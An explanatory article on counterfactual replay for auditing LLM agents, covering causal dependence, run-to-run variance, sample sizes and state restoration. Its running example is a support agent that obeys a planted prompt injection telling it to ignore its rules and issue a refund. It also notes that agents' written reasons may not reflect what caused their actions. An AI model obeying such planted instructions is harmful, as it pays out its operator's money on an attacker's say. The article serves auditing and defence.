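# Counterfactual replay as a method for auditing the behaviour of AI agents

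## What counterfactual replay is and what it is for

Counterfactual replay is a way of finding out what an AI agent's behaviour depended on. An investigator returns to the start of a recorded run, or to a point partway through, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue from there. If the outcomes tend to differ from those of replays with nothing changed, the agent's behaviour depended on the thing that was changed. Developers use the method to find the step at which an agent went wrong. Investigators can also use it after an incident to explain why an agent leaked a file or paid the wrong person.

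### The agent loop

An agent in this sense is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) act through tools, which are functions such as a database lookup, a web search or a payment. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines its standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests, which takes four turns. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests,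 and then reports that they pass.

The growing prompt is the agent's context, and it contains all the information the model has apart from what it learned in training. In Codex, every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation gets too long and the program replaces it with a shorter version. Replay is feasible on the model's side because giving the model an earlier context again returns it to the state it was in then. The databases and payment systems outside the model are harder to restore.

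The same context need not lead to the same action, though. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random. The probability of a whole response $w$ of $T$ tokens, counting the marker that ends it, is the product of the separate draws:

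$$p(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each token the model draws affects the odds for all the later ones. An agent that happens to begin with "First I should check the policy" will probably make a different tool call from one that begins with "The customer wants a refund". Developers can often reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely token. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the output of hosted models varies even at 0, because rounding errors change with the number of requests the provider processes together. Some recent models do not accept a temperature setting.

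### A refund and its transcript

Shah, whose paper presents an open-source replay tool, also supplies a good example. A customer-support agent receives a message with an instruction planted in it, telling the agent to ignore its rules and refund the order in full. (Security researchers call this a prompt injection.) The agent finds the order in the shop's database, settles on a refund, pays the money out and sends the customer a polite confirmation. In Shah's notation a run is

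$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_n, o_n), y]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting context, $a_k$ is the agent's $k$-th action and $o_k$ is the observation that follows, usually a tool result. The agent draws $a_k$ from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$. The policy $\pi$ is the model with its settings, and $s_k$ is the context just before the action, made up of $s_0$ and every earlier action and observation. The investigator chooses an outcome function $Y$ that gives each finished run a score between 0 and 1, and the last entry, $y$, is that score. In the refund example, $Y$ is 1 if the agent issued a refund and 0 otherwise.

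| Part of the run | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| $s_0$ | The shop's rules, the tool descriptions, and the customer's message with the planted instruction |
| $a_1, o_1$ | The agent looks up the order; the database returns the order record |
| $a_2$ | The agent writes that it will refund the order (no tool result) |
| $a_3, o_3$ | The agent calls the refund tool; the payment system confirms |
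| $a_4$ | The agent writes the confirmation to the customer |
| $y$ | 1 |

Suppose, going a little beyond Shah's version, that the order record shows the parcel came two weeks late, and that the shop's rules let the agent refund late orders. The transcript then can't show whether the refund depended on the planted instruction, though that is the obvious explanation. An agent that would have refunded this order whatever the message contained could produce the same transcript, word for word, as one that would have refused without the planted instruction. The two agents differ in what they do when they get another message, and the transcript contains only this one.

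A fuller log would not separate them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including the documents the agent read and its written reasoning. To re-create an incident, it also calls for the exact model version, the temperature and random seeds, and the state of the tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after. Actual logs often contain less. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. In the refund case, such a log would lack $o_1$, so the run could not be restarted from the decision. Some of the reasoning may be missing too. Bolin explains that Codex receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block.

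Even a complete log is only a list of events. The traces in *$A^2E$* (2026), an auditing system for agents, give each operation a start time, an end time, a status and a link to the operation that triggered it. Such a link shows that a model call led to a refund call, but not what in the context made the model request the refund. The guidance for developers in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers inputs, tool calls, outputs and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Software can record the first three as they happen, but influence is not an event. The nearest thing to it in a log is the agent's own account of its reasons, which, as Ezell and colleagues warn, does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. If $a_2$ reads "the parcel was late, so a refund is fair", that is only a clue to why the model requested the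 refund.

The best justification in the record is also not necessarily the cause of the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports a decision from the things that influenced it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. The late parcel may justify the refund without having caused it. An auditor who only checked whether the shop's rules allowed the refund would pass this run, and the shop would keep paying anyone who planted the same sentence.

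Judges that read transcripts often fail to identify the step that made a run fail. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark in which a judge reads a failed run and names the step responsible. *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches along the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. Newer models will presumably do better, but their answers will still be guesses about what the agent would have done otherwise. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody should report such a guess as a cause until someone has run the agent to test it, or shown on verified cases that the guesser is reliable. They also had two LLMs classify 41 papers on agent failures. One found 22 papers that changed an agent's history or state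 in mid-run, while the other found only 13.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines them. All three levels apply to the refund.

The observational level concerns what tends to occur together, such as whether refunds are more common among the shop's logged runs when the message contains a planted instruction. This is $P(y \mid x)$, which can be estimated from logs. A difference in refunds may not be due to the instruction, however, because customers who plant instructions may differ from other customers, for instance by doing it mostly when they have a late parcel to complain about. Pakhomov and Nijkamp faced a similar problem in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs under attack.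 Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had reached the agent through a service's response rather than through local files, but 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way by design. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data did not show that the route made any difference.

In an intervention, the investigator changes something and observes the result. Here, the investigator runs the agent many times on the message with the planted instruction and many times on the same message without it, then compares how often the agent pays. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid do(x))$, where *do* means that the investigator set $x$ rather than only observing it. The customers' habits no longer bias the comparison, because the investigator decides which runs contain the instruction.

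The counterfactual question is about a single run that has already happened. The agent read the planted instruction and paid. Would it have paid on that occasion if the instruction had not been there? The answer is expressed as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never settle questions at the level above. To illustrate the gap between the last two levels with invented numbers, suppose the agent issues a refund in 80% of runs with the instruction and 30% of runs without it. If a run with the instruction ended in a refund, the chance that it would have ended differently without the instruction is between 62.5% and 87.5%. It is 62.5% if all the chance factors that produce a refund without the instruction also produce one with it, because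 then 30 of every 80 refunds would have happened anyway. It is 87.5% if the chance factors that produce refunds in the two cases overlap as little as possible, because then only 10 of every 80 would have happened anyway. More replays of this kind will estimate the 80% and 30% more precisely, but they will not narrow the range between 62.5% and 87.5%.

A narrower definition has to specify how the random draws of the original run carry over to the edited one. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, hold the sampling noise fixed, and they criticise the language-model literature for using "counterfactual" loosely. The distinction between interventions and counterfactuals is disputed. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention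 already involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that the two levels still differ in one technical sense. For a sampled agent, the difference is at least concrete, because the replay either reuses the original run's random draws or makes new ones.

Much of the work called "counterfactual" resamples the randomness in a run and so answers the interventional question. *CausalFlow* (2026) defines a "counterfactual intervention" as replacing one step of a failed run and re-executing the steps after it. Shah runs the agent forward many times after an edit and calls the results counterfactual trajectories. The interventional question is usually the right one for repairing an agent, since the repair has to work on future runs. Answering it is not enough to settle a dispute over who is responsible for a single payment.

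### Where an investigator can edit a run

Shah's tool offers five operations, each of which changes one thing at step $k$ and lets the agent decide everything afterwards anew.

- *Redraw an action.* The context stays as it was and the agent chooses again, which shows how much hung on the luck of that one draw and those after it.
- *Force an action.* The investigator writes $a_k$, for example a call that passes the case to a human colleague.
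- *Replace an observation.* The order lookup returns a parcel that arrived on time.
- *Edit the context.* The planted instruction disappears from the customer's message.
- *Swap the model.* A different model takes over from step $k$ onwards.

When an agent searches for information, its observations are a natural thing to change. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) keeps the logged run up to a search step, deletes one document from the list of ten results, and replays from there. It repeats this for every document at every search step.

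Besides deletion, Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to edit the context: repairing errors in the history, inserting an error where there was none, replacing the history with inert text of the same length, and keeping the words but attributing them to a different source. In an experiment they cite, Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims between the model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or a memory, and the rate at which models openly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the refund example, an auditor could therefore keep the planted sentence but have it come from the order database instead of the customer.

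### What it means for an outcome to depend on something

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, followed by traces of information passing from one step to another, and then signs of progress along the way. They define a step's contribution as the score of the run minus the score of the same run with that step replaced by a baseline. With a sampled agent, however, both scores are single draws. The refund could be missing from a replay because the investigator removed the planted instruction, or because the agent happened to choose differently this time. *Bridge Evidence* attributes any change in the agent's behaviour after a deletion to the missing document "and to nothing else", which holds only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly with the document left in.

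The definition therefore has to concern distributions, as it does in Shah's tool. An outcome depends on a part of the run if an edit to that part changes the distribution of outcomes:

$$P(y \mid do(\text{edit at } k)) \neq P(y \mid \text{no edit at } k)$$

Each side of the comparison is called an arm. In both arms, the agent starts from the same moment and samples all its later actions again. When $y$ can only be 0 or 1, the size of the dependence is the difference between the rates at which $y = 1$ in the two arms. In the invented case above, those rates are 80% and 30%, so the difference is 50 percentage points.

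Dependence in this sense is always relative to a moment, an edit and an outcome function. Deleting the planted instruction before $a_1$ may sharply reduce the refund rate, but deleting it just before $a_3$ may hardly change the rate, because the context still contains the agent's own statement that it will refund the order. Forcing the agent to do something else at $a_3$ and then stop prevents the refund by construction, so the result is uninformative. Redrawing $a_3$ will mostly give the same refund call, since, as Shah notes, that call only carries out what the agent decided one step earlier. If the outcome function instead scored the politeness of the confirmation, the planted instruction might not matter at all.

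An unchanged refund rate also does not rule out the planted instruction as a cause. If the late parcel and the instruction were each enough to produce the refund, deleting only one would not change the rate. The rate would fall only in a replay with both deleted.

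## Paired runs and the variation between identical runs

The simplest comparison of two arms is an A/B replay. The investigator runs the same agent on the same task twice, changes one thing in the second run, and compares the results. Both runs start at $s_0$, so the investigator does not have to rebuild the agent's state from the middle of a run. The comparison is difficult because two runs often differ even when the investigator changes nothing.

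### From comparing compilers to comparing agents

Software engineers made this kind of comparison long before LLM agents existed. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes giving the same randomly generated program to several C compilers. If one compiler gave a different result from the others, it might have a bug. The testers didn't need to know the right answer in advance, which is hard to work out for a randomly generated program. Not every difference was a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. McKeeman's team therefore discarded test programs that broke the standard's rules, and printed only a few digits of decimal numbers so that rounding differences would not be mistaken for bugs. This left few enough differences for an engineer to look into each one.

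The same method works for two versions of one program. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes how engineers at Google run both versions on the same input. The equivalent for language models is to replay old tasks on a new model. OpenAI does this before a release, under the name Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Everything before the reply stays fixed (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). OpenAI searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour it has not seen before, estimates how often each kind will occur, and checks the estimates against real traffic after the release.

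Those estimates are rates over many conversations, so random variation in any one reply has little effect on them. It matters much more when a developer finds a single conversation in which the old model's reply was fine and the new model's is bad. A compiler should give the same result each time it gets the same program, so a single difference shows that two compilers behave differently. A language model can give different replies to the same conversation, so the developer can't blame the change of model for the bad reply until both models have answered that conversation several times.

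### How often identical runs disagree

Suppose the agent issues a refund with probability $p$ in both arms, so that the edit has no effect. Two single runs disagree if the first ends in a refund and the second does not, or the other way round. Each of these has probability $p(1-p)$, so the chance of a disagreement is

$$2p(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.4$ this is 0.48, so an investigator who runs each arm once will see a difference almost half the time even when there is no effect.

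A real effect is hard to distinguish from this variation in a single pair of runs. If the two arms have different rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, one run from each arm will disagree with probability $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$. For the invented rates of 80% and 30% in the refund case, this probability is 62%. In 6% of pairs, the agent issues a refund only in the run without the planted instruction, which is the opposite of the real effect.

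How much identical runs vary depends on the task. Results are mostly consistent on tasks the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and vary more on tasks in between. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one setup five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, an agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three identical runs, but only 14 all three times. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models, and the share of tasks whose score varied ranged from 18% to 46% across models.

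Average scores are much steadier. The overall score in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole evaluation three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, too little to change how the models ranked. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs can have nearly the same success rate but different results on many individual tasks. Someone investigating a single refund therefore can't rely on a stable benchmark score.

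Even success rates averaged over hundreds of tasks can vary enough between identical runs to mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature. They ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The success rates of the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

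A graded score does not remove the problem either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. After they removed the runs that broke the rules, the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095 on average, which was less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 among a typical pairing's own runs. When they moved three of the agents to a larger model, the mean score rose by 0.0091. This was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so the improvement was almost certainly real, but someone who ran each model once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

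### How many runs a comparison needs

The first remedy is to repeat both arms and report an interval for the difference. If an investigator runs each arm $n$ times and observes rates $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$, an approximate 95% interval is

$$(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A) + \hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n}}$$

Suppose the agent pays in 12 of 30 runs with the planted instruction (a rate of 0.40) and in 6 of 30 without it (0.20). The observed difference of 0.20 is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the one observed.

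It's better to choose the number of runs beforehand. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

| True rates in the two arms | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 12 |
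| 0.40 and 0.20 | 79 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 354 |
| 0.40 and 0.35 | 1,468 |

Halving the difference to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. With thirty runs per arm, a test would detect a difference between true rates of 0.40 and 0.20 only about 40% of the time. For graded scores, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka approximate the number of runs needed per arm as $16\,\text{sd}^2/\text{gap}^2$, where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to detect. By that rule, detecting the effect of changing to a larger model needed about 21 runs per arm, and telling two agents apart on the same model needed between 39 and 113.

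Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at smaller numbers, such as 9 runs to detect an improvement of two percentage points and 36 to detect one point. But each of their runs covers all 500 tasks, so much of the noise averages out within a run, whereas an investigation of a single incident has only one task to repeat.

The investigator should also alternate between the arms, because companies that host models can change the software behind a model's name at any time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their two models on consecutive days. They found no drift within the larger model's runs, and a similar gain in an earlier batch in which the two models' runs had overlapped, but they could not rule out a change at the provider.

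### One run per arm: Counterfactual Trace Auditing

An investigator can compare everything an agent did during a run as well as its outcome. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*. They study skills, which are short documents of instructions that a developer attaches to an agent, for example on how to write safe shell scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did each of 49 programming tasks once with a relevant skill and once without it.

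Their software sorts the events of each run into types, such as reading a file or executing a command, and groups them into phases such as implementation and debugging. Within matching phases, it lines up stretches where the agent's written reasoning is similar. It records a divergence wherever the actions that follow differ: the agent worked on another file, wrote different content to the same file, got a different result, or acted in only one of the two runs. A set of rules then labels the divergences with patterns such as "surface anchoring", in which the agent copies text from the skill that doesn't fit the project.

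With the skills, the share of tests passed rose by 0.34 percentage points on average. It was unchanged on 45 tasks, rose on three and fell on one. The same pairs of runs contained 696 divergences, about 14 per task, and the rules attached 522 labels to them. According to the abstract, the skills "substantially reshape agent behavior".

The counts alone can't support that conclusion, because the study has no pairs of runs under the same condition. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same 200 questions ten times each and found 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. Programming tasks leave more room for variety. If two runs without the skill typically diverge in 12 places, the skill accounts for about two of the 14 divergences, but if they typically diverge in three, it accounts for about 11.

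Across 49 tasks, chance tends to cancel out of the mean difference in pass rates, because lucky runs on some tasks offset unlucky runs on others. Chance divergences add up instead, because the count for a task can't fall below zero.

Surface anchoring labels are unlikely to arise by chance, because the rule requires text that appears in the skill and in the run with the skill but not in the other run. More than half of the labels, however, are for extra error checks or for content that the task did not ask for. The rules for these also look for a connection with the skill, but a document about shell scripts will have something in common with most shell scripts. One step of the procedure looks only for files that the agent wrote with the skill and never touched without it, so it also counts extra files that appear in that run by chance. Zhou and colleagues could test for chance labels by comparing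 two runs without the skill, treating one as if it had the skill, and counting the labels that the rules still attach.

Zhou and colleagues call the contrast descriptive rather than causal, because they did not control for sampling and other sources of randomness. They had planned three runs per arm on 17 tasks, but chose to cover all 49 tasks once with the same budget. Some of the single runs look erratic. On one task, the agent used about a hundredth as many tokens with the skill as without it. It seems more likely that the run without the skill was unusually long than that the skill saved that much work.

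The case for comparing whole runs is still good, because the pass rate alone can miss a skill's effects. On 37 of the 49 tasks, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill, which left little room for improvement. A skill can also help and harm in the same run, for instance by pointing the agent to the right file but also prompting it to write an unnecessary one, which can leave the pass rate unchanged. On the shell-script task, the pass rate rose by 18.2 points, although the rules also detected ten cases of surface anchoring.

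The comparison can also suggest what to test next. On the one task where the pass rate fell, by 20 points, the skill ended with a step telling the agent to commit and document its work. The agent stopped there, whereas without the skill it went on to validate what it had written. None of the labels covers this difference, and the evidence is only one pair of runs. But anyone could test whether the final step matters by deleting it from the skill and running both versions many times.

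### Measuring the noise floor

To find out how much of a difference is due to the edit, an investigator can run each arm several times and compare runs within an arm as well as across arms. Let $d$ be any measure of how much two runs differ, such as the number of divergences. If $X$ and $X'$ are two runs from arm A, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from arm B, the excess difference is

$$\Delta = E[d(X,Y)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[d(X,X')] + E[d(Y,Y')]\big)$$

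where $E$ stands for the average over many pairs. The second term is the noise floor. It includes both arms because an edit may also make the agent more or less erratic. If the edit does nothing, $\Delta$ is zero.

With a yes-or-no outcome, and $d$ equal to 1 when two runs disagree, $\Delta$ equals $(p_A - p_B)^2$. In the refund case, runs from different arms disagree 62% of the time, while runs from the same arm disagree 32% of the time in one arm and 42% in the other. Subtracting the average within-arm rate gives an excess of $0.62 - 0.37 = 0.25$, which is the square of the 50-point difference in refund rates. To judge whether an excess could be due to chance, the investigator can shuffle the runs between the two arms many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce an excess at least as large.

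The height of the floor depends on what $d$ measures. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them, and hypothesizes that the sequence repeats much more reliably. If so, a comparison of tool names will have a much lower floor than one that counts every change to a file's content, as Counterfactual Trace Auditing does.

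When an LLM judge scores the runs, the judge also adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* measured this noise by having the judge score the same finished runs three times. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points, about as large as those from repeating the runs.

The recorded run is no substitute for new runs of the unedited arm, because people usually replay a run in which something went wrong, and such a run is not typical. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated previously scored tasks, the recorded successes tended to come out worse and the recorded failures better. If an agent issues a refund in 40% of runs and an auditor starts from a run in which it did, 60% of replays will end without a refund even if the edit has no effect, and the edit will seem to have prevented it. The unedited arm should therefore consist of fresh runs and, if the replay begins partway through,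 of placebo replays that go through the same restoring procedure.

### Testing many edits, and testing for regressions

An auditor will usually want to test several edits. If none of 20 edits has an effect and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, if the tests are independent. The Holm correction keeps that chance at 5% or below. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. With 20 edits, the smallest p-value must be 0.0025 or less. Detecting a difference between 0.40 and 0.20 at that level takes about 150 runs per arm instead of 79.

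*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds such statistics into a testing tool for developers who have changed an agent's prompt, tools or model and want to know whether the agent has got worse (a regression). The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. If an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and the developer requires a success rate of 85%, the verdict is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval, about 79% to 96%, includes 85%. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85% and the agent passes.

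The tool can save runs by testing sequentially. After each run, it updates a score for how much better the results fit a lower success rate than the required one, and it stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. In experiments with four models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, this took 22 runs per check instead of 100, but these were easy cases because the agents succeeded in every run. Bhardwaj's formula gives an average of just over 50 runs to test for a drop to 80% when the agent's true success rate is 90%.

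One of the tool's rules makes it more likely to miss regressions than Bhardwaj's proof allows for. The tool reports a regression only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum set by the developer. If the true drop is exactly that minimum, the observed drop will fall short of it about half the time, so the tool will miss at least about half of such regressions, however many runs the developer does.

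Bhardwaj also compares runs by a "fingerprint", a list of 14 numbers describing features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the cost. With about 20 runs per check, the fingerprint test detected a change in behaviour 86% of the time according to the results table, or 79% according to the text. Tests of the success rate, which stayed at 100%, detected no change. Bhardwaj treats the 86% as the test's power to detect real changes. But the experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation, so it is unclear how many of the detections were correct. Comparing two batches of runs from the same unchanged agent would show how often the test raises a false alarm.

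The full version of the tool has a reported saving of 100% because it analyses recorded runs instead of making new ones. Recorded runs are enough to check whether an agent broke a rule in the past. But a new version of an agent has no recorded runs yet, as Bhardwaj notes, and neither does the edited arm of a replay.

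## Restoring the agent and its world to an earlier moment

Paired runs from $s_0$ can show whether the planted instruction in the refund case made a difference, but not whether it still mattered by the time the agent requested the refund. To test that, an investigator has to restart the run partway through, with everything the agent could see or act on restored to its state at that point. Any difference in the restored state is a second edit that the investigator did not choose and may not notice.

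### What an investigator has to rebuild

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between the history the agent sees, the state of its environment, and the state of its running processes. The replay must also use the same model and serving software as the original run. In the refund example, the parts just before the refund call at $a_3$ are as follows.

| What to restore | In the refund example | What can go wrong |
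|---|---|---|
| Visible history | The shop's rules, the message, the order record and the statement at $a_2$ | The agent decides on different information |
| Environment | The order database and the payment ledger | A lookup returns an order that someone has since changed |
| Process state | Positions of random number generators, the clock, open connections and logins | The refund tool reads today's date and rejects the claim as too old |
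| Model and serving software | The model version, its settings, its numerical precision and the hardware | A slightly different model makes the decision |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a replay protocol for tool-using agents, adds some easily forgotten parts, such as the agent's stopping rule and the parser that reads the model's replies. It also recommends recording the sampling settings the software actually sent to the provider, as well as those the developer requested.

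The environment alone can change results a great deal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt started from a correctly repaired project, but 36.5% when each started from the project as earlier attempts had left it.

An edit can also make the history contradict the environment. Suppose the agent has paid a refund, and the investigator deletes the refund from the agent's context but leaves it in the ledger. The agent may then look up the order and find a refund that its context does not mention, which would never happen in an ordinary run. This replay measures only how the agent responds to the edited context in a world where the refund has been paid. To measure the whole effect of the refund, the investigator has to restart from a point before it was paid or change the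 history and the ledger together.

### Re-execution, snapshots and resumed conversations

One way to restore a program to an earlier moment is to run it again from the start and feed it the same events. Programmers have long done this to study crashes that are hard to reproduce, using debuggers like the one O'Callahan and colleagues describe in *Engineering Record and Replay for Deployability* (2017). As *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) explains, most of what a program does is deterministic, so a recorder needs to log only the nondeterministic events, such as outside inputs, the order in which threads run and the results of calls to the operating system.

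For an agent, the main events of this kind are the model's replies and the tool results. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy records all the agent's external traffic. During a replay, the network is cut off and the proxy answers the agent's requests from the recording. The tool reproduced the recorded run in all 250 replays across five workloads.

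That result does not mean the model would repeat itself. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping evidence of agent runs, points out that "replay" can mean either running a live model again or reconstructing a run from stored replies, and that only the second guarantees the same output. A reconstruction can help an engineer find a bug in the agent's program, but it can't show what the model would have done after an edit.

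A counterfactual replay needs stored replies up to the edit and a live model after it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, describes how to do this. The software restarts the agents from their initial state. Each time they call a model or a tool, it checks that the call matches the recorded one in position and content and, if so, returns the stored result. At the chosen step, it applies the edit and reconnects the agents to live models and tools. This works only if the program behaves deterministically between calls and the investigator separately restores any outside state that matters. For example, the investigator may need to restore a payment to the ledger, because replaying the stored confirmation does not do so.

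The alternative is to execute the tool calls again in a fresh copy of the environment. Min and colleagues, whose work Pakhomov and Nijkamp examine, did this at 590 points in runs on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. To check the restoration, they computed a hash, a short value that in practice is the same only for identical data. They computed it from the list of steps to re-execute rather than from the resulting state, so the hashes would match even if a random result in one step made the restored environments differ.

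A snapshot is a copy of the state itself, saved at the chosen moment and loaded later. Loading it avoids repeating a long run and makes it easy to start many runs from the same point, but it restores only what someone thought to save. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also had trouble with snapshots on AppWorld. They copied the saved database files back into place, but the software had kept the databases in memory and kept using those. It gave no error message, and they noticed only because they compared the contents of the databases after the restoration.

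The easiest method is to resume only the conversation, by sending the model the recorded messages again. This is enough to find out what the agent would do next, because the next action depends only on the context and the model. An auditor therefore doesn't need a database to test whether the agent would request the refund at $a_3$. But once the agent calls a tool, the state of the environment matters.

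### The 24 snapshots

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools to fill slots in a grid. In place of a language model, they used a fixed program that had the right answers and tried each slot up to ten times. The only randomness was in tool failures, which occurred on 5% of calls in one condition and 20% in the other.

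With the tool failures switched off, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of a snapshot at a time and compared their hashes, which matched in all 144 tests. Comparing hashes also revealed all 45 changes that they deliberately made to single fields.

They then switched on the tool failures and compared five restored copies with the live run at each of 24 moments. Each copy ran in a process with the same random seed as the live run. A seed is the number from which a random number generator computes its whole sequence of draws. The five copies agreed with each other at all 24 moments, but they differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

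The snapshots did not record the random number generator's position in its sequence. The live run had already used some draws before the snapshot, but each restored copy started again from the seed. Suppose the seed gives the draws 0.62, 0.03, 0.41, 0.77, 0.90 and 0.35, and a tool call fails when the draw is below 0.05. If the live run made three calls before the snapshot, its next three calls use 0.77, 0.90 and 0.35, and all succeed. Every restored copy instead uses 0.62, 0.03 and 0.41, so the copies agree with each other only because they all make the same error, failing on the second call.

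Sharing a seed in this way brought the copies hardly any closer to the live run than unrelated draws would have. If calls fail with probability $f$, two unrelated sequences of $n$ calls differ somewhere with probability

$$1 - \big(1 - 2f(1-f)\big)^n$$

At a failure rate of 5%, two unrelated sequences of failures have about a 50% chance of differing within seven calls. Given the lengths of the continuations, Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that unrelated sequences would have differed at about 45% of the moments for the lower failure rate and 84% for the higher one. The copies differed from the live run at 38% and 83% of the moments, respectively.

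When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the generator's position with the snapshot and restored it before each continuation, every difference disappeared at both failure rates. Re-executing the recorded steps also matched the live run at all 24 moments, because it makes the same draws from the generator.

The final grades never differed in any condition, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. Comparing only outcomes would therefore have missed the flaws in the original snapshots. A language model might instead respond to a failed order lookup by apologising to the customer and passing the case to a colleague, which would change the outcome. The experiment did not include a language model, so it is still unknown how often such errors alter the behaviour of real agents.

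### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that a claim based on a restored state should come with a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which continuations from that state agree with a reference continuation when nothing has been edited. The investigator sets the required rate in advance and uses the same policy to choose actions in both the restored and reference continuations. The reference has to be the live run or a separate re-execution of it, since restored copies can agree with each other and all be wrong.

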